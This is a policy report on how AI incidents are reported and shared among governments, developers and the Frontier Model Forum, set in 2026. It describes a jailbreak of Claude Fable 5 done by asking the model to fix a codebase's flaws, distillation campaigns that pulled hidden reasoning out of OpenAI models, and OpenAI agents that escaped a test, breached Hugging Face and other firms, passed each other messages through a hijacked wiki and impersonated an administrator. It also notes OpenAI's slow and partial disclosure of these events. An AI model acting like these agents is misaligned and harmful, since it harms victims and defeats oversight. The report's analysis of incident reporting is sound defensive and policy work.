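Commerce sent the letter quickly and in secret, which would suit an emergency pause. But it did not have to show its evidence to a court or to Anthropic before the order took effect, which makes a mistake harder to catch.

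### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5 was safe to sell only if its safeguards held. Amazon got past them within two days. Officials had the NSA check Amazon's findings and told POLITICO that they felt they had "proof". The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that Amazon's Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised security risks with the administration.

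Anthropic's response troubled officials as much as the jailbreak did. They thought the company was dismissing the finding as an isolated case when it should have fixed the flaw or paused access. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer found the government's side persuasive. On this reading, officials who suspect that a dangerous ability is reaching foreigners should stop the release first and argue about the technical details later.

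Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behavior and left the other safeguards working. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

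Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) supports this with tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If those results are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards can be jailbroken in some narrow way, so a government that applied this standard consistently would halt almost all new models.

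Anthropic's comparison is the most detailed public evidence about the jailbreak, but the company was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake. The NSA's findings are not public. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both the old and new versions extraordinarily strong. This makes the government's alarm look excessive, but the comparison with other models covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. On June 12, nobody could rule out that a variation of the technique would produce something worse.

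The jailbreak may have been only the last of several reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had government approval to give an earlier Mythos model to 111 organisations, then told officials it had added about 50 more. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute about military uses of its models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the earlier feuds had nothing to do with the order.

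An automatic pause would have needed a threshold that both sides had already accepted, and none existed. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique.

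By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria. It might score high on the others, because a simple request to fix some code takes little skill and is easy for other people to think of. The companies would still have to decide how to combine the scores and what total justifies withdrawing a model.

### What users lost

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access the same evening. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the withdrawn product. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for software that called Fable 5 without their staff's knowledge, because some products switch to the newest model automatically.

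Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees, even Canadians and Britons, from research and development. Some of the people who might have helped repair the safeguards may therefore have been unable to use the model.

Access returned to Americans first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", which were major US firms and government agencies, to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and people abroad could use Fable 5 again the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved US organisations. Foreign companies that wanted to use it to find flaws in their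 own software still had to wait.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

The US government could cut off access to Fable 5 in Seoul or Paris by sending Anthropic a letter, because Anthropic controls access to the model everywhere. The same letter would have had no effect on copies of Kimi K2.7 running outside the United States.

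### What only a government can see

Intelligence agencies sometimes know things about a developer's customers that the developer does not. Some weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it complied quickly. The customer was reportedly a South Korean company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in news reports said the suspicion was baseless. A customer's prompts would not necessarily have revealed such a link, so Anthropic could not have acted on this suspicion without the government.

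Classification makes this kind of evidence hard to pass on. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) warned that detailed knowledge of how hostile states and groups seek dangerous AI abilities will stay behind "highly classified walls". A developer may then receive an instruction without the reasons for it. The June 12 letter contained no specific details, and Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks stalled on Tuesday. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game", where players agree on the rules as they go, and supports proposals for a permanent government center for AI threat information.

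Governments also test some models before release. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can examine unreleased models from competing developers, who would not normally show them to each other. Governments could therefore notice if several companies are approaching the same dangerous ability. In the United States, companies submit models voluntarily under an executive order of June 2, 2026.

Pre-release tests can justify delaying a launch, but they only show what testers have found by that point. The US and UK governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. A person close to Anthropic told POLITICO that the US government had not objected to the launch. Amazon's researchers then found something that all these testers had either missed or not thought important.

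A government can also compare reports from companies that do not trust one another. If three companies describe the same failure, their reports are less likely to be an attempt to damage a competitor. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. These promises cover only Anthropic, so the government could compare Anthropic's reports only if competitors sent similar ones.

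### The federal reporting line since October

The White House responded to Anthropic's October 9 disclosure of the visa applications by demanding that AI companies report such incidents immediately, according to Axios. But no federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of a test, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The demand relied on political pressure, which may be considerable when the government has recently taken a company's best models off the market.

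The leaders of President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. One of its three subjects is "model control and accountability". The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan adds that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

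In mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, at least for the next 12 months, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company, and its post is a weak source that dates a Thursday meeting to November 14, a Saturday. If the account is right, officials had concluded within about a month that threats alone might discourage companies from reporting.

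Advice to federal agencies offers companies limited protection, because an agency could decide not to follow it and a victim or a state attorney general could still sue. A company whose agent had broken into a hospital would still have good reason to consult its lawyers before writing to Michael.

The same post describes Michael's reporting protocol as still in development. In December, the administration set its first deadlines for carrying out the White House accord, the voluntary commitments AI companies signed in September. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies would create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines concern how companies supervise themselves. As of December 5, there appears to be no finished protocol specifying which incidents companies should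 report, how quickly, or to whom.

### Deadlines in California, New York and the EU

State and European laws do have deadlines, but they leave out many of the incidents that would matter to a pause.

| Law | Deadline | Which incidents | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents", narrowly defined | Yes |
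| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Essentially California's definition | From the start of 2027 |
| EU, AI Act | Without undue delay, with limits of 2 to 15 days for particular harms | "Serious incidents" | Yes |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta found that none of the AI breakouts so far had clearly met the definition the three states share.

California officials said the Hugging Face breach was below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there were no reports that OpenAI's agents had physically hurt anyone.

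OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's non-binding guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation.

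GovAI wants mandatory reports to include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. If the takeover that OpenAI discovered on July 5 had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required the company to tell a regulator by July 8, three days before the July breach. A 15-day deadline would have allowed OpenAI to wait until July 20, the day it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

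An early report would have helped only if someone had acted on it, which OpenAI itself had not done. A regulator with the authority to ask why the agents behaved this way might have kept them stopped for longer, but the reporting deadlines alone don't give a regulator that authority.

GovAI's brief also recommends more reliable ways to attribute an action to an AI agent, rules on which data developers must keep, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Anthropic already requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it can study jailbreaks, and says the change has hurt its dealings with customers. A legal requirement would impose the same burden on its competitors. The brief also proposes trials of safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly.

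### How quickly the evidence moves

None of these government channels works in real time. The June warning led to an order in about a day, and it happened that fast because one chief executive could reach a cabinet secretary by phone. A smaller company with the same evidence might have waited much longer for an answer. Pre-release tests take place before customers use the model, and legally required reports can arrive days after the developer discovers an incident.

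Companies can add further delay by waiting until they fully understand what happened. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. Michael's system could shorten such delays by accepting incomplete reports and giving companies a contact who answers at any hour. To trigger an automatic pause, it would also have to receive data directly from companies' monitoring systems, and the administration has not announced plans for this.

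## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement between competitors

Competing AI developers can also warn one another directly, without going through a government. The best-known arrangement for this is an agreement among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. All the members had signed it by March 2025. The agreement covers several kinds of evidence that would matter to a pause, but no member has to share anything, and outsiders do not receive what members share.

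### What the members agreed to

In July 2023, the founders asked the Forum to set up secure sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with members' experts and lawyers on what companies could share and how to protect those companies legally. They settled on three categories of information. The table's last column adds 2026 events that seem to fit each category.

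| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could weaken a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data | Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, methods of attack, threat indicators | Fraudulent accounts that copied Claude's abilities |
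| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, model autonomy | OpenAI's agents escaping from a test |

The threats category concerns attacks on AI models, so an attack by a model fits it poorly. If a rogue agent broke into a hospital, the network address it used would not clearly qualify. The agent's ability to escape and break into computer systems would qualify as a capability of concern. A member could therefore find it easier to share a general description of its model's abilities than the details a victim would need.

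The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses of shared information, including improving safeguards, testing models, detecting misuse and finding flaws in a member's own systems. The brief ties these uses to safety and security, so a company should not use a rival's jailbreak report to win customers. The entry on incident response covers only plans made in advance, and none of the nine uses clearly allows a member to pass a warning to a victim outside the Forum.

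The Forum has published this summary but apparently not the agreement itself, which might contain an exception for emergencies. It is also unclear whether a warning goes to every member or only to those the sender chooses, and whether there is any deadline for sending one.

### What the Forum says members have shared

The earliest exchanges the Forum describes were briefings for researchers at other companies on material that members were publishing anyway, including Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had gone on to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful work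 in biology and cybersecurity.

The issue brief says that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but does not describe any of them. The Forum has not published how many warnings members sent, how long they took to arrive or how often a company declined to share something. The published description does not show whether members exchange information daily or share a few documents a year. The Forum also gives no example of a member pausing a model because of another member's warning.

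The June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 should have been an easy case for the agreement, since Amazon and Anthropic are both members. It is unclear whether the Forum had any part in Amazon's warning to Anthropic. A company that finds a flaw in a product can contact its maker directly. The Forum would have been more useful for warning Google or OpenAI, whose models might have had the same weakness.

### The exchange on copied models

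The best-documented use of the agreement concerns distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers until Anthropic examined them together.

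Anthropic called for rapid, coordinated action. Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect copying of their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, called the plan a strong first step and expected the companies to report their findings publicly.

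A shared channel suits this problem because the copiers use several companies' models at once. According to a joint advisory on distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026, six Chinese developers spread their requests across providers so that none would notice the whole campaign. When a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. They also bought access through resellers that hid who the real user was. The agencies advised AI developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare their records. Several Forum members are both developers and cloud providers, but the resellers are not members.

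The exchange did not stop the copying. The advisory reports that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, two months after the exchange became public. The copying might have been worse without the exchange, but no one has published figures to show this.

Another campaign began in the first week of July, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into revealing reasoning that the company normally hides from users. OpenAI made the campaign public on September 30, about twelve weeks after the earliest activity it observed. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it offered no hard evidence. It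 is unclear when OpenAI noticed the campaign, or whether it privately warned other members before September 30.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had left copiers with around 90 to 99 percent less data. If that holds up, better defenses at each company may matter more than exchanging warnings.

### Why news of a company's own failure is different

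OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had a commercial reason to share what they knew about the copying of their models. A Chinese developer that successfully copied any one company's model could undercut all three. A company that blocked a group of accounts could also expect the same people to try its rivals next. Warning those rivals made its own block more effective, and it could hope for warnings in return. Sharing the information did the company little harm because it described someone else's misconduct.

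A company that reports its own failure has much less to gain. Suppose OpenAI had told the other members in late June that its agents were scanning its internal network and passing each other messages. Anthropic and Google could have checked their own tests for similar behavior. OpenAI would have received nothing directly in return, and its closest competitors would have learned that it was struggling to contain its models. The Forum's rules restrict how competitors could use that information, but OpenAI would have had to trust them to follow the rules and to keep the information from leaking to customers or regulators.

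Developers sometimes disclose their failures. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach a day after the two companies matched their evidence, and released preliminary findings to "help defenders understand what happened" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). But Hugging Face had already reported the attack publicly, and OpenAI could hardly have expected its role to stay secret for long. Anthropic's admission on July 30 is better evidence of willingness to disclose, because the two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

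There are also signs that OpenAI is reluctant to disclose incidents. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and one imitated an administrator's username. In September, Moody (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months before it became public. When OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach in August, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

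The Forum's own argument gives members a strong reason to share such cases. The Forum argues in its issue brief that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary sharing channels, because reports of every anomaly could overwhelm a regulator. On this reasoning, OpenAI's alert of June 27 and the takeover it found on July 5 were suitable to share through the Forum. If members keep such events to themselves, neither regulators nor other developers will hear about them in time.

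### The July breach as a test

Hugging Face could not have received a warning through the agreement because it is not a member. JFrog and Modal are not members either. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed that OpenAI's agent had compromised an account there, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*. In February 2026, the Forum planned a trial of sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies, so a website that hosts models or a small cloud provider would probably have had to wait.

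The Forum also does not appear to give outsiders a way to warn its members. With such a channel, Hugging Face could have sent its evidence in July to six of the most likely companies, including OpenAI, in one message. An emergency address for victims would cost little to set up, although someone would have to check the messages and protect any stolen credentials in them.

There appears to be no public evidence that a warning about the breach passed through the Forum. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions updates on the company's blog and at the Black Hat conference, both after the attack. OpenAI's public admission prompted Anthropic, a Forum member, to begin searching its own records on July 23. Anthropic would probably have started sooner if it had received a detailed private warning earlier. But the Forum's exchanges are confidential, so members could have discussed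 the breach without any public sign of it.

An early warning among members could not have protected Hugging Face, but it would have had some value. If OpenAI had reported the takeover on July 5 and Anthropic had reacted as it later did, Anthropic could have started its search 18 days earlier and notified its own three victims around July 9 instead of July 27. This assumes Anthropic would have taken a private warning about a rival's tests as seriously as a public scandal.

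### Who is outside the Forum

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) gives the most recent dated list of the Forum's members. Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on June 4 that there were six: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No later list confirms the membership as of December 2026, so it may have changed. The most important absences from the June list are these.

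| Outside the Forum | Evidence it could hold |
|---|---|
| SpaceX, which develops the Grok models | Training and test logs, customers' prompts |
| Nvidia | Chip sales and location readings |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese developers | Tests of their models, accounts on their own services |
| Other developers of open-weight models, such as France's Mistral | Training logs and tests from before release |
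| Hugging Face, Modal and other hosting companies | Traces of intruders, customer accounts |
| Governments | Intelligence, results of pre-release tests |

SpaceX's absence weakens even the exchange of information on copying. The September advisory lists Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, so SpaceX may have evidence the other companies need, and it may need their warnings just as much. Some members release open-weight models, including OpenAI with gpt-oss-20b, but many companies that offer such models are outside the agreement.

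The performance requirement for membership is fairly loose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least a year, so a company could be several months behind the leaders and still qualify. The requirement would not necessarily exclude the best Chinese developers, but members are unlikely to invite companies they accuse of copying them. A warning about a dangerous ability that appears in both American and Chinese models would need another way to reach Chinese developers.

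### How far a pause could rely on an industry body

An industry body can send a warning directly to people who know how to act on it. An engineer who builds safeguards can test a new jailbreak the same day, while a general regulator may first have to find an expert. The Forum argues in its issue brief that a narrow agreement brings the right technical teams together and spares them many irrelevant reports. Meserole similarly asked Congress to favor "signal rather than volume". He recommended strengthening existing channels, including the Forum's, as "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch".

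This is plausible for jailbreaks, where the members already have a working exchange. It is harder to judge for emergencies because the Forum has not published how quickly any warning reached the other members. The Forum mentions secure technical infrastructure, but the shared material it describes sounds more like documents and collections of examples than the live data needed for an automatic pause.

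Meserole's testimony also contains evidence against relying on the Forum to inform governments. He argued that the hacking abilities of the latest models should not have surprised anyone, since they followed a trend visible for nearly two years, but he acknowledged that policymakers' awareness of it was relatively low. In 2023, the Forum's founders had asked it to help companies share information with governments. In May 2026, it was still exploring how to do so through its agreement, though some members had their own voluntary arrangements with the US government.

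The companies that would have to report their failures fund the Forum through membership fees and have representatives on its board. The Forum does not lobby, and Meserole said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. But his preference for existing channels suits the Forum, which runs one. He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law, which he said would be especially valuable on distillation. Members may therefore have been unsure how much they could legally share, even where their interests agreed.

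Nothing the Forum has published suggests that it can order a member to stop a model or punish a member that ignores a warning. The Forum's 2024 membership criteria did require companies to show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a model's deployment. A member should therefore have an internal process through which it could act on a competitor's warning, but the member decides whether to do so.

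Three members are planning a separate organisation that might go further. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. This Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA is an industry-funded body that can fine or expel American brokerage firms, but a federal regulator supervises it. Without such a regulator, the new body would probably have only the powers its members agreed to give it, and a company that disliked a decision might be able to leave.

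## Emergency response teams and sharing centers: the US system for automatic threat warnings

Network defenders have exchanged warnings with competitors and foreign governments for decades. Many countries have a computer emergency response team (CERT), which receives reports of attacks and passes on warnings. Firms in one industry, such as banking or water supply, often belong to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which does the same for its members. People write most of these warnings for other people to read.

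In 2016, CISA, which acts as the national CERT in the United States, launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service that passes threat indicators between organisations' computers in real time, with most steps automated. According to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*, the service is free and open to foreign governments and companies. AIS is probably the closest existing model for the data feed an automatic pause would need, but few organisations use it and it was not designed for warnings about AI models.

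### How a warning travels

Suppose Hugging Face had belonged to AIS in July 2026 and wanted to warn others about the hostname and storage account it had found in its logs.

An organization sharing threat indicators through CISA's automated system first puts them into STIX, a standard language for describing threats. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) 2.0 Submission Guide* (2021) describes a submission as a set of linked objects with fixed fields. One object holds the indicator, which is a pattern to search for, such as any connection to a certain address. Another describes the sender. Because the fields are fixed, a receiving program can copy an address into a list of blocked connections without a person interpreting written text.

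Hugging Face's computer would then have sent the file to CISA's server over TAXII, a set of rules for exchanging such files. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021) lists what a company needs beforehand, including a TAXII program, a digital certificate costing about $200 and a signed agreement on securing the connection. A victim is unlikely to arrange all this during an attack. It can use a web form or email instead, but analysts must then process the warning by hand.

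The sender has to remove personal data that is not directly related to the threat, but can leave in the email address behind a phishing message, for example. FCW's *DHS unveils post-CISA privacy assessment* (2016) explains that CISA's system then deletes any field outside a permitted set and runs automated tests on the rest. If the tests suggest that personal data remains, a person has to review the warning, and it no longer travels in real time. A hostname would normally pass without review, but an AI agent's transcript, which may be full of names and private messages, would probably have to wait for a reviewer.

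The sender also chooses a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), an international standard for how far a recipient may pass information on.

| Label | Who may see the information | What AIS does with a company's submission |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Named recipients only | Refuses it; the company has to email CISA |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need it | Sends it to federal agencies only |
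| Green | The wider security community, but not the public | Sends it to all participants |
| White (called Clear since 2022) | Anyone | Sends it to all participants |

AIS treats an unlabelled submission as Green. If a cautious company chose Amber, its warning would reach the government but no other developer or cloud provider, so the people best able to stop an agent might never see it. The labels also depend on trust, because participants promise to follow them but have the technical ability to ignore them.

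A separate label controls who learns the sender's name, and by default CISA tells nobody. This protects a victim's reputation, but a developer that recognised its own agent in a warning could not phone the victim to compare records. It would have to ask CISA to put them in touch.

Finally, CISA adds a score showing how far other sources confirm the indicator and places the warning on one or more feeds. Participants' programs collect it from there, and each participant decides what its programs do next. Some may block an address immediately, while others just store it.

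At this last step, most recipients would have searched their records for the July hostname and found nothing, but OpenAI would have found many matches because the hostname was its own. An analyst there could easily have mistaken so many matches for a fault in the feed.

### Why participation fell

The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, reviews the service every two years. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these figures.

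| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume of shared indicators collapsed in 2022 because a single federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million of them, stopped taking part. The number of participants had already halved the year before. The inspector general's 2024 review, as reported by The Record, attributed that drop partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The Washington Times (2024) attributed the program's troubles to security concerns, which do not explain the earlier loss of participants.

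Participants also had practical reasons to lose interest. CISA officials told the auditors that commercial security products did not consistently support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII. A company could therefore receive a warning and be unable to load it into its own tools. Some federal agencies lacked money and staff for automatic sharing and tended to be reluctant to send data about their own incidents this way. DHS OIG (2022) had earlier found limited progress on the quality of the information.

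The recovery in 2024 was mostly due to one security company, which joined in March and passed on data from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators on the public feed and 83 percent of those on the federal feed. Without this company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. If it left, the volume could collapse as it did in 2022. The yearly total adds the feeds together, so it probably counts most indicators twice.

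Volume is a poor measure of usefulness, since one hostname could have mattered more in July than a million old addresses. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those interviewed called the service useful, but participants who ignore the feed were probably less likely to answer.

CISA spends about $1 million a month on AIS, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. The inspector general recommended that CISA decide whether to keep the service. CISA agreed to weigh the costs and benefits by June 30, 2026, and said it had no immediate plans to close AIS, even if the 2015 information-sharing act, which protects companies that share indicators, expired.

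CISA does not appear to have published its decision. The service was probably still running in early 2026, since a January listing from the software company Filigran, *CISA AIS* (2026), offers a connection to it. In November, business groups asked Congress to renew the act for ten years, according to Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026).

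### What an AI warning would look like

AIS can already carry some pause signals.

| Warning | Fit with the format | What a recipient's program could do |
|---|---|---|
| The network address an agent attacked from | Good | Block it and search past connections |
| The name of an account an agent stole | Good | Search for logins by that account |
| The fingerprint of a malicious package | Good | Find and remove exact copies |
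| The fingerprint of a stolen model's weights | Good, until someone alters the file | Find exact copies on machines it can search |
| A jailbreak | Mostly as written text | Little, unless a person reads it |
| "This model behaves dangerously in tests" | Only as written text | Nothing, unless a person reads it |

The first four are things a program can look for in a log or on a disk. A program could look for a stolen password too, but sending a working password to a hundred organisations would be reckless, and the account name is usually enough.

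The statement about test behavior gives a program nothing to search for. A sender could put it in a written note, but programs such as firewalls could act on it only if the message had separate fields for the model, its version, the test, the result and the recommended response. STIX has no standard object for an AI model, and AIS's 2021 rules do not support custom fields. The rules also exclude STIX's incident object, so an organisation could send the address an agent used but not a structured record of the whole attack.

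Engineers could add the missing fields fairly easily, but agreeing on what the entries mean would be harder. Two companies that report the same network address are describing the same thing, but two that report "dangerous autonomy" may have run quite different tests.

Mistakes would also do more damage. A company that blocks a harmless address may lose some connections until somebody notices, but if it automatically stops using a harmless model, every product built on that model could fail. AIS's confirmation score helps when several sources have seen the same threat, but the first warning about a new danger has no other source to confirm it. Because AIS hides senders' names by default, a developer accused of releasing a dangerous model might not know whether the accuser was a victim or a competitor.

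AIS can also carry defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking certain traffic. The legal definition excludes measures that disable or substantially harm another party's system without its consent. A message could therefore suggest that a cloud provider halt some of its own machines, but AIS is not a channel for remotely shutting down other people's computers.

### Attempts to adapt the system to AI

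CISA published an AI playbook in January 2025 for members of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of companies and agencies that plan cyber defense together. It explains how to share information about incidents and flaws in AI systems, what protections apply, and what CISA will do with the information. The playbook could help with warnings that do not fit into Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), since a person can explain a model's behavior in a report, but members choose what to share.

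In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a new center for exchanging warnings about AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC devoted to a technology instead of an industry. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert hospitals, banks and power companies. A developer's warning could therefore reach potential victims, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement apparently doesn't provide for.

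Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo right now" and knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. As of December 5, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, there was no public sign that the center had opened.

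The IT-ISAC, the existing center for technology companies, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government did not need a new one for AI. It said that AI is "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal" and that nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing. Existing centers already discuss AI threats, know their members' systems and have trusted ways to exchange information with the government. The IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but an existing center could start sooner. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a trial with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments to explore how AI can help defend their networks.

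The argument works well for criminals who use AI to write phishing emails, but less well for the July breach, in which no human attacker was using AI as a tool and a useful warning would have described the agents' behavior. An existing ISAC could set up a group for such cases, but like a new AI-ISAC, it would need frontier developers to join and report their own failures.

The government moved faster on software flaws. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps get them repaired. It could have handled a report like the one OpenAI sent JFrog on July 6, but it launched eight days after that. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) stresses that companies should report active attacks through other channels. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative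 for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them.

DHS has also had to rebuild a forum where companies and officials discuss such plans. In March 2025 it ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let them meet in private since 2006. In February 2026, while CISA was still developing the successor, ANCHOR-CI, Andersen told reporters it would allow topic-specific working groups and include companies that had no clear place in the old council, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

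AI developers could be among them, since the government does not treat AI as a separate critical infrastructure sector. A report in August 2026 urged the government to make AI its own sector, with CISA as the lead agency (described in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). A group like this could agree on the missing fields for AI warnings, but it would be too slow to handle the warnings themselves.

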